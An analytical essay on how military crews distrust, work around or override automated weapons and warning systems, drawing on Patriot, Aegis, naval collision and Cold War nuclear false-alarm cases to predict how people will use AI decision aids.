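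The documented savings in interceptors are large. Konyk (2026) reports in *One missile per target* that a Ukrainian Patriot commander's unit fires one interceptor at each target. Standard practice may call for two to four against some difficult targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Patriot crews use one interceptor against ballistic missiles*. Both reports are based on a video that the Ukrainian military released, and neither gives the share of single shots that missed.

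That share determines whether the saving is worthwhile. Suppose an interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting and 16 missiles arrive.

| Way of firing | Interceptors used, on average | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One at each missile | 16 | 4.8 |
| Two at each missile | 32 | 1.4 |
| One at each missile, then a second at any that survive | 21 | 1.4 |

Firing one interceptor, then a second only if the first misses, protects as well as firing two at once and uses about a third fewer interceptors, but the crew needs time to see whether the first shot hit. Faster authorisation could provide some of that time, so automatic fire need not waste interceptors if the system can be set to wait for the result. Against a ballistic missile that gives the crew only a second to decide, there may be no time for a second shot however the crew authorises it.

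Unnamed analysts cited by Kyiv Post suggest that during the 2026 war with Iran, Gulf crews often left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover, whereas Ukrainian operators stayed at their posts and controlled engagements manually. The report gives no figures for how often Gulf crews did this. Automatic mode can keep defending a site while its operators shelter, an advantage not included in the sums. This matters when the enemy is aiming at the battery, as Russia was on 16 May 2023.

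A Ukrainian officer sent to advise in the Gulf said he was astonished by reports that defenders were firing as many as eight Patriots at a single target, sometimes a cheap drone. If each missile has a 70 percent chance of hitting, three give a 97 percent chance of destroying the target, and the other five add less than three percentage points. The report doesn't establish that automatic mode caused these launches. Crews can also waste interceptors when firing manually, and the officer complained that the defenders were firing "thoughtlessly".

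In RUSI's *Lessons US and Gulf could learn from Ukraine’s air defence warriors* (2026), airpower specialist Justin Bronk ranks Ukraine among the world's leaders in air defence command and control. His praise covers the whole command system and doesn't credit Ukraine's success to manual control specifically. Ukrainian crews also had four years of practice, had far fewer interceptors than Gulf crews, and faced a different mix of weapons, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of manual control.

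Army Recognition's *Why the US-made Patriot has become Ukraine's last line of defense* states that Ukrainian crews' familiarity with automatic engagement modes proved especially useful during ballistic missile attacks, when human reactions alone would have been too slow. This may not contradict the other reports, since crews could have used automatic mode for the fastest threats and manual control for the rest, or changed their practice as interceptors ran short. Measuring the harm from manual control in Ukraine would require the number of missiles that got through in each mode, which none of the reports gives.

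### The costs of automatic fire

Firing too many interceptors in one raid leaves fewer for the next. The United States and its allies fired more than 800 Patriots in the first four days of the Iran war, according to Kyiv Post, more than Ukraine had received in three years. The Moshe Dayan Center reports that in the first 72 hours the Gulf states used more PAC-3 interceptors than the manufacturer makes in a year. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reports that by July the Pentagon was warning about dwindling stocks. In August, Ukraine was urgently seeking more Patriots while some European countries kept theirs for their own defence, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026).

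In the salvo equation, a battery with no interceptors has no defensive capacity, however quickly it can authorise a shot. Manual control may therefore let through missiles today that automatic fire would have stopped, but save enough interceptors to stop a larger number next month. Which loss is greater depends on how soon new interceptors arrive and what the missiles that get through would hit.

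This trade-off would change if each shot were cheap and plentiful. *It's not science fiction* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a panel where Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, argued that commanders facing massed drones worry most about running out of interceptors. He wants them to trust directed-energy weapons, which use energy beams instead of missiles, and expects people to move gradually out of the firing loop. His company would benefit from that trust, but his point about ammunition is sound, because saving scarce interceptors is one of the main reasons to restrain automatic fire.

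Friendly aircraft would still be in danger. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters that were chasing drones. Kyiv Post quoted a Ukrainian officer who called it "clear negligence", but didn't report which mode the Kuwaiti crews were using. The losses are evidence that friendly aircraft are at risk in a crowded sky, but they can't be counted as a failure of automatic fire.

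### Automatic fire for some targets only

A crew can keep much of the speed of automatic fire by allowing it only in one direction or against one kind of target. Aegis crews can do this with doctrine statements, and by 2003 Patriot had a simpler version in its automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

Suppose ten missiles arrive and the crew has 87 seconds, as before. The system takes 4 seconds for each missile that fits the automatic rule, and a person takes 12 seconds for each of the others. If the rule covers five of the ten, clearing them all takes 80 seconds. If it covers only four, clearing them all would take 88 seconds, so one missile gets through. The crew can therefore make half of the decisions themselves and still stop all ten missiles.

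The crew could use the rule for threats that are fast and hard to mistake for aircraft, and spend its own time on ambiguous tracks. That should also keep automatic fire from wasting interceptors on drones, provided the software can tell drones from missiles.

However, restricting automatic fire by target type is unsafe if the software misidentifies a target. In 2003, Patriot's ballistic-missile mode didn't protect Lieutenant White's F/A-18, because the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile. Restricting automatic fire by direction doesn't depend on identification in the same way, but leaves the exempt direction less well defended.

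The crew must also switch on the rule before the attack. If they spend the first 20 seconds of the attack doing so, only 67 seconds remain, and the rule has to cover seven of the ten missiles instead of five.

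## How workarounds hide faults from commanders and designers

Workarounds can hide equipment faults, much as small raids can hide the drawbacks of manual control. If a function fails and the crew gets the job done another way, they may see no need to report the failure. The commander, the designer and the next watch then go on assuming that the function works.

### How a fault drops out of sight

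Suppose 20 ships have the same software fault, which causes five failures a month on each. Crews clear 98 of the 100 failures by restarting the system and report only the two that a restart doesn't clear. The design office receives two reports a month, as it would if the system had failed only twice.

Knowledge of a fault can also disappear aboard a single ship. If each watch has a 90 percent chance of telling the next one that a function is unreliable, the people on duty after seven handovers have a 48 percent chance of knowing, unless they find out for themselves.

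Restarting a system is quicker than writing a report, and a report may lead to a repair that the ship's schedule does not allow time for. After two fatal destroyer collisions in 2017, Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said operational pressure had led commanders to "rationalize declining standards", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*. In its review, the Navy also blamed a reflexive "can-do" attitude for letting risk build up unrecognised.

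### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which let sailors steer and set the speed from touch screens.

Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, describe months of trouble with the new system. By March 2017 the ship's engineers were calling it "unstable". In August it issued alerts on 63 occasions, mostly about steering, and most were quickly cleared. The Navy had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board, so the crew usually just restarted the system.

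The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often had his crew steer in backup manual mode. The table compares that mode with the normal one, using accounts by Miller and colleagues and by Singapore's Ministry of Transport, which also investigated the collision.

| | Computer-assisted manual (normal) | Backup manual |
|---|---|---|
| How sailors steer | Wheel or touch screen | Wheel |
| What carries the order to the rudder | Steering computer | Analogue circuits |
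| Moving control to another station | Sailors at both stations must acknowledge it | Any station can take control by itself |

The designers deliberately left the acknowledgement out of backup manual mode so that, if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors elsewhere can take over the steering without waiting for a reply.

#### How the crew lost control

Sanchez ordered backup manual at about 04:36. Some 45 minutes later, he saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the speed at once, and told the crew to move the speed controls to the neighbouring station. While doing so, somebody accidentally moved the steering there too. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concludes that this could happen only because backup manual had removed the safeguard against it.

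The helmsman turned the wheel, felt no response and called out that he had lost steering. Neither he nor the sailor beside him realised that the other station had control of the steering. The crew had also separated the controls for the two propeller shafts, so when Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, only the left shaft slowed. That swung the ship further left, towards the tanker. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

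The steering had worked throughout. But after so many steering alerts, another failure must have seemed plausible. Miller and colleagues write that the captain and his deputy focused on the steering while the mismatched propeller shafts turned the ship.

Backup manual may also have interfered with the emergency procedure. The procedure's first step was to press a button that would have returned control to the helm. Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, notes from the board's report that the officer in charge of the watch skipped this step because she thought the ship was already in backup manual, although it no longer was. The helmsman also mistakenly thought the button would send control to the back of the ship.

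#### Whether distrust explains the captain's choice

According to Miller and colleagues, Sanchez chose backup manual mode because he had lost faith in the system. He ordered it within a minute of a false alarm at about 04:35. He had also discussed the system with two other captains, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters.

However, The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) reports that Sanchez didn't give the earlier alarms as a reason. The reasons he gave investigators were that backup manual linked the control console to the steering more directly, and that his crew felt more at ease using it. He said this preference dated from the system's sea trial, before the 2017 faults. The order could therefore have come from habit, so distrust probably contributed but isn't established as the cause.

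#### What commanders and designers could see

McCain's crew told others about the navigation system's faults. Navy technicians came aboard in January 2017 but couldn't reproduce one of the main errors, and in August the ship was heading for Singapore partly so that programmers could examine the system. Yet a Navy official told ProPublica that the database for tracking problems in major ship systems contained no report mentioning the navigation system until 2018. Anyone who searched it before then for a pattern across the fleet would have found no sign of the troubles that people dealing with McCain knew about.

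The use of backup manual steering was harder to see than the alarms. Written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal mode, but the safety board found that backup manual was common on McCain and similar ships. Singapore's ministry, which got its information about the ship from American authorities, calls computer-assisted steering the most frequently used mode. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, but the ministry's description could also reflect the written guidance rather than what crews did.

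A designer who believed the guidance would have relied on two sailors to acknowledge every transfer, but on several ships that protection was often missing. Steering without it contributed more directly to the collision than any of the faults that may have encouraged the practice.

### USS Fitzgerald

Two months earlier, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald had collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven of the destroyer's sailors. Navy Times' *The ghost in the Fitz's machine* describes an internal report by Rear Admiral Brian Fort, who found a crew used to working around broken equipment. The electronic chart system on the bridge would lock up and take several minutes to reset, and technicians had taken parts from the captain's set to keep it running. Technicians were due to inspect the system in April 2017, but the Navy changed the ship's schedule and cancelled the visit.

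Sailors also kept one radar's automatic tracking switched off because they believed it caused problems. One told investigators that they didn't "want to mess it up". Instead, a petty officer pressed a button about 1,000 times an hour to follow four or five vessels, although the radar could have tracked 50 automatically. It is hard to say whether their distrust was justified, because technicians in port couldn't reproduce the faults.

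The ship's records made its equipment look better than the sailors found it to be. They listed that radar as operational although it was degraded, and someone had covered a dead control button with masking tape. The crew had requested new buttons 194 days before the collision, but Fort's team found no casualty report, the message used to warn commanders that a ship has lost a capability. An officer planning the ship's next mission may never see a request for parts.

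These faults can't be shown to have caused the collision. In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), the safety board identified the probable cause as the bridge team's failure to take early action. It also faulted the operations room for not helping the bridge track nearby ships, and working radar controls might have helped with that.

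### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea and shot one down. The sailors on watch believed their identification equipment was working, when it had been failing for weeks. They had not switched off the automation.

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. American aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that night, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. Besides IFF, the crew had Link 16, a data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions.

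#### The faults and the people who didn't know

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the IFF failures that sailors described to investigators. Some replies on the display were out of date, some encrypted replies didn't appear, and some replies didn't match tracks from the network ships use to share radar data. These faults came and went, so a sailor who glanced at the display at the wrong moment could easily think it was working.

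Link 16 had also deteriorated over several weeks. According to Marine Corps Times, it was down for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the shooting. Investigators found that an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working contributed to the error.

The watch in the ship's operations room changed while the fighters were returning to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction and saw the fighters as unknown contacts.

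A crew that doesn't know its IFF has failed can misread a missing reply. Suppose ten tracks approach the ship, nine of them friendly aircraft and one a missile. If IFF works and only 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a silent track has about a 69 percent chance of being the missile. If the ship's IFF is down, all ten tracks are silent, and each has only a 10 percent chance of being the missile. A crew that knows about the failure will look for other evidence, but one that doesn't will be far too confident that a silent track is hostile.

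#### The shootdown

Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. They mistook the first fighter, a tanker that had just refuelled the second, for an anti-ship missile and fired at it. The fighter's two airmen saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected. Gettysburg then fired at the second fighter. Its crew lit the afterburners and watched the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Task & Purpose reports that the ship tracked a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

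Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer overseeing the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

#### Who was responsible

The hidden faults help explain the captain's decision to shoot, but the investigators still judged it "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They noted that he had been in a position to understand and reduce the problems with both the equipment and his crew's skills. They also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

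The ship was also at a disadvantage because it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. Its helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before they fired. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble too.

TWZ writes that the IFF failures weren't properly reported up the chain of command, while Marine Corps Times writes that the strike group left them essentially unaddressed. Both accounts could be true of different failures, but better reporting would fix only the first problem. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged more questioning and better support.

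The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion as causes. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16.

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, so other crews had probably encountered it, though it is unclear how many had reported it. The Navy says it has spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the ships' Aegis systems, a figure that covers more than the IFF repair.

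### When a workaround leads to a repair

A workaround can also draw attention to a fault if the crew uses it openly. After Patriot units put their launchers on standby in 2003, the Army replaced this improvised safeguard with a purpose-built one. But Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft by then, and those deaths may have done more than the workaround to prompt the change.

The Navy's repairs followed accidents too. After the McCain collision, it told every destroyer crew how to avoid losing track of who had control of the steering, and planned to install physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and 32 existing ones. None of the three naval cases includes a report that got the equipment fixed before anyone was hurt, so they can't show how often reporting works. Successful reports would also attract much less attention than collisions.

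Reporting a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2014, Navy officials learned that part of the navigation system later fitted to McCain malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships. They made a workaround the official procedure, telling sailors to delete tracks before reaching that number. This left crews with a less complete picture of the sea around them.

A useful report has to reach several people who need different things from it:

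- The next watch needs to know which function is unreliable and what not to conclude from it. "IFF is down, so a missing reply means nothing" would have been more useful aboard Gettysburg than a list of symptoms.
- The commander needs to know what the ship can no longer do, even if the crew is coping. A repair request for radar buttons doesn't provide that.
- The designer needs a count of every failure, including those that a restart cleared, and a record of what the system was doing each time.

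The designer's record matters most for intermittent faults. McCain's alerts in August 2017 averaged about three a day. If they came at random, a technician who spent four hours aboard had about a 60 percent chance of seeing none. Finding nothing on such a visit is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, but without a log the technician has no other evidence.

Somebody also has to compare the reports from different ships. Sanchez and two other captains had the same opinion of their navigation system, but they had shared it in conversation rather than in reports. When several crews independently avoid the same function, the cause is more likely to be its design or the training for it than a quirk of one crew.

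If crews reported more faults, more of their reports would be mistaken. Fitzgerald's technicians complained that some of the faults sailors reported were really operator errors, and a repair office that receives many such reports may start to discount the rest, as crews do with alarms that are too often false. The office still shouldn't discard the mistaken reports, because many reports of "operator error" may be evidence of a faulty design. The safety board found that the design of McCain's touch-screen controls had made the fatal operator errors more likely.

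## When refusing the machine's answer prevents harm

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack, and the people on watch didn't believe them. This wasn't strictly disuse, because relying on the warnings would have helped nobody, but they couldn't be sure of that at the time. These cases are the best argument for tolerating some disuse, because the same willingness to doubt a machine can lead a crew to neglect a good system or to reject a wrong answer.

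### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, analysed missile warnings inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979, screens there, at the Pentagon and at the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

The attack was a simulation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that simulation software under test on NORAD's computers somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one. It later got a $16 million test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning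 System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The satellites and radars had detected no launches, which exposed the warning as false. Operators couldn't reject it by its appearance because it had all the signs of an all-out attack, as Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Comparing command posts didn't help either, because they were displaying the same false data.

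The Union of Concerned Scientists says the satellite data failed to confirm an attack after six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. Both could be right, since they describe different moments. Meanwhile, missile crews had received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters had taken off. The president's airborne command post had also taken off without the president on board.

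The Union of Concerned Scientists also writes that leaders "decided against retaliation", which suggests they had considered it. There is little evidence that they did. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, though they had reason to play the incident down. No one convened a missile attack conference, the stage at which the president joins the discussion.

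### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

Seven months later a different fault produced more false warnings of attack, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

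At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had detected no launches. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed launches of land-based missiles, and a Pentagon display showed more launches from submarines.

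Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce.
- The command posts were receiving different numbers from one another.

SAC could check the sensors itself because the satellites and one type of radar sent it data directly as well as through NORAD. So the crews believed one automated source over another rather than rejecting automation in general.

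On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. SAC's crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that a software change meant to recognise a repeat of the error didn't do so immediately.

Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements conflict less than they seem, because bomber crews can start their engines too soon even when nobody is close to ordering an attack.

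The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same fault could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, because Soviet submarines had launched four missiles in an exercise only 11 weeks earlier. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

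The best-known story about these false alarms is hard to date. William Odom, then a colonel, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him first that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then that 2,200 were. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and so does the figure of 2,200, since a fault that turned zeros into twos could produce it, though not 250. However, the memoir that the story comes from attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November.

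### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked alerts from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite viewed the base at a shallow angle, which normally reduced the sunlight reaching its sensors. But near the equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. This explanation is an inference from the geometry, and it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to add a satellite that watched the same bases from another angle.

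Petrov judged the alarm false because he believed the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. Physics Today adds that he doubted the satellites and that ground radars showed nothing. But the radars gave only about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites, so even a real missile would not have appeared on radar for the first quarter of an hour. Until then, his only grounds for doubting the alarm were the small number of missiles and his distrust of the satellites.

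The small number of missiles was good evidence but not conclusive, because Soviet leaders also feared a strike aimed at killing them before they could respond, and that might have needed only a few.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says his decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war, but that probably overstates his power. Several levels of command stood between him and any decision to launch, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but the General Staff seems to have received the warning already, since he recalled its officers calling him for information.

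Still, his superiors were primed to expect an attack. From 1981, the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, Soviet forces might have gone to higher readiness, which could itself have been dangerous.

### A test for when to refuse

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing between a person and a machine by comparing their expected losses. The comparison requires each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the cost of each kind of error, and how likely a real problem is in the first place. In the same spirit, manual control of a weapon is better than automatic control when:

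p × (extra manual misses) × (cost of a miss) < (1 − p) × (extra automatic false shots) × (cost of a false shot)

Here p is the chance that a track is hostile. The left side is the expected loss under manual control, and the right side is the expected loss under automatic control.

Suppose the miss rate for hostile tracks is 20 percentage points higher under manual control, and each miss kills 300 people. Suppose also that the rate of firing at harmless tracks is 1 percentage point higher under automatic control, and each false shot kills 2 people. Manual control then causes an average of 60 extra deaths per hostile track (0.20 × 300), and automatic control causes 0.02 extra deaths per harmless track (0.01 × 2). The total extra deaths are equal when there is one hostile track for every 3,000 harmless ones.

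| Situation | Chance that a track is hostile | Extra deaths per 1,000 tracks, manual | Extra deaths per 1,000 tracks, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Break-even | 1 in 3,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Rising tension | 1 in 500 | 120 | 20 |
| Attack | 1 in 10 | 6,000 | 18 |

The crew and the machine are equally good in every row. On the quiet patrol, the crew is right to distrust automatic fire because it would kill over 30 times as many people as manual control. But if the crew still distrusts it during the attack and keeps manual control, over 300 times as many people die as would under automatic fire.

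The result depends heavily on the invented figures.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance that a track is hostile |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,000 |
| A false shot kills 290 people, as aboard Iran Air Flight 655 | 1 in 22 |
| One false shot in 100 also starts a war that kills 100,000 | 1 in 7 |
| The machine fires at only one more harmless track in 20,500 | 1 in 600,000 |

The third row helps explain why a captain in tense but peaceful waters might keep the firing decision even if he expected an attack fairly soon. The last row uses the rate at which Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, when there were about 4,600 coalition flights for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. That ratio slightly favours manual control with the original figures, but strongly favours automatic fire with Patriot's actual rate. Neither result is reliable, because most of those flights probably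 never came near a battery, but a crew deciding during the war wouldn't have had better figures.

The extra misses under manual control also vary. An alert crew facing a single missile may miss no more often than the machine, and manual control is then better no matter how likely the track is to be hostile. In a saturation attack, a crew may run out of time and miss far more than 20 percent.

Some tracks are also more likely to be hostile than others on the same day, so automatic fire limited to the most suspicious tracks can pass the test even when automatic fire at every track fails it.

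Nuclear warnings are an extreme case. A false launch could kill hundreds of millions of people, while waiting does comparatively little harm, because retaliation doesn't stop missiles already on their way and submarines can retaliate later. Refusing to launch on a warning is therefore the less harmful choice even when the warning is probably true. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a ship's crew, because a missile may hit them while they wait for proof that it is real.

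### What refusal needs in order to protect people

A crew needs enough time to check the warning before it has to act. NORAD had time for an eight-minute check in November 1979 because land-based missiles take about half an hour to arrive. A month earlier, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, and a real one would have hit before an eight-minute check ended. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as saying the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

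The crew also needs information that the machine's fault doesn't affect. If a satellite and a radar each report a false attack on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on only one day in a million. But if two screens display the output of a single computer with the same error rate, both will be wrong on one day in 1,000, and their agreement will make the error more convincing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little independent information, because they couldn't see the wider air picture.

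The crew also needs a practised fallback. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, American duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, about seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They knew whom to call and which reversible precautions they could take, such as starting engines. After the June alarms, the command centres also kept a secure telephone line constantly open between them. Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the open line would let people override a false indication faster.

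Frequent false alarms can give people practice, but they can also make them careless. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the data were false. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began just after false data appeared.

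A crew can use a fallback without knowing what went wrong. MITRE, a research organisation, describes a scheme from 1976 that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. A crew needs only to detect the failure to refuse a false warning. The American crews detected it within minutes, but NORAD didn't trace the fault until after it had reproduced the warning three days later.

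Finally, someone must have the authority to refuse. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, so he had to alert them even if he doubted the warning. After that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting them. Formal authority may not be enough if officers expect punishment for using it. Soviet investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for faults in equipment that the Soviet Union had rushed into service. An officer who knew this might confirm the next alarm to protect himself.

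### Why successful refusals are hard to count

Nobody knows how often people have correctly refused a machine's answer. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false warnings caused by its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. A six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 didn't become public until 2012. Petrov's decision stayed secret until the early 1990s, according to Russia Matters.

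Even the official records differ on whether the alarm of 6 June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. GAO lists it among the alarms that did. Hart and Goldwater don't, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level.

These cases were possible nuclear attacks, and many people saw them. A radar operator who overrules a wrong label and lets an airliner pass may leave no record, whereas if he shoots it down, investigators will reconstruct his actions almost second by second, as they did for the crew of Vincennes. A crew that leaves automatic fire off may also prevent a shootdown without finding out, because the system never fires by mistake.

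Suppose refusing the machine's answer prevents 90 disasters and causes 10. If investigators document all 10 it caused but only 5 it prevented, refusal will appear harmful in two-thirds of cases, when it was harmful in only a tenth. The cases of harmful disuse aboard warships and aircraft therefore can't show how often disuse is harmful, however carefully investigators studied each one.

The nuclear record may be biased the other way. If someone had believed a false warning and started a war, there might be no archives left to describe it. The known false alarms all ended safely, but the record could look the same if the risk had been much higher and the world had been lucky.

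Recent cases are no easier to count. Keating describes a September 2026 CNN report that American forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported nuclear components aboard. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. The report doesn't explain how, so it is unclear whether someone doubted the AI or an unrelated check caught the mistake.

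Crews could collect better evidence without waiting for an accident. Aegis crews already test their doctrine statements on real traffic with the weapons disabled. If they logged every harmless track that the system would have fired at, they could estimate its false shots. They could also use exercises with simulated missiles to count the hostile tracks that the system catches but they miss.

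## What the record predicts for AI decision aids

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how militaries now use AI software to analyse intelligence, recommend targets and give commanders ranked courses of action. A person still makes the decision, so crews can neglect these aids or rely on them too much, as crews did with Patriot and Aegis. The record of older automation is a fair guide to AI aids when crews can see their mistakes, but a much poorer one when the mistakes stay hidden.

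| What the AI aid does | Closest older counterpart | What disuse looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies objects in images | Patriot's automatic identification | The operator ignores the labels |
| Ranks targets | Aegis's ordering of threats | The operator works through the targets in his own order |
| Summarises intelligence | A sailor's spoken report aboard USS Vincennes | The officer reads the original reports instead |
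| Recommends actions | Patriot's semi-automatic mode | The commander rejects the plan or never opens it |

Vincennes is the loosest comparison, because a person made that mistake. But the captain, like an officer reading an AI summary, relied on a clear report while contradictory data were on a display he wasn't using.

### How AI aids differ from older automation

Investigators could establish that Stark's gun was on standby and that an operator had muted its alarm. An AI summary often has no such setting. An officer can read one and disregard it, and the software will log only that he opened it. He can also rely on a summary unknowingly if a colleague has pasted it into a briefing. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover AI decision aids, so it sets no standard for how closely people must check them.

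Wrong answers can also be much harder to recognise. A track that jumps across a radar screen looks suspicious, but a language model can present an invented fact in the same polished prose as a true one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of a model that attributes a nonexistent article to a real author or journal. The Modern War Institute warns that confident, precise output can make a statistical prediction look like definite guidance.

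Updates can make a crew's experience out of date. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars, in which the company changed the driver-assistance software remotely and gave drivers notes they could skip but no training. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be worse. A military unit may have its whole AI model replaced. In March 2026, Defense One reported that the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's products while military planners were still using them. A former senior official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users.

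An AI decision aid can give different answers to the same question, even if it hasn't been updated. A user who reports a bad answer may therefore be unable to reproduce it, much as technicians couldn't find the faults in USS John S. McCain's navigation system.

Finally, users may never find out that an aid was wrong. A Patriot crew that shoots down a friendly jet will find out, but a staff officer may never learn that a summary left out an important report.

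### Five predictions

The record supports five predictions about AI aids, though not equally well:

1. Operators will use an aid less if they see it produce more false positives.
2. Early errors will cost more trust than later successes restore.
3. A heavy workload will increase reliance on an aid just as it makes checking harder.
4. Workarounds will make an aid's official reliability look better than it is.
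5. After a serious accident, policy will swing from too much trust to a blanket restriction.

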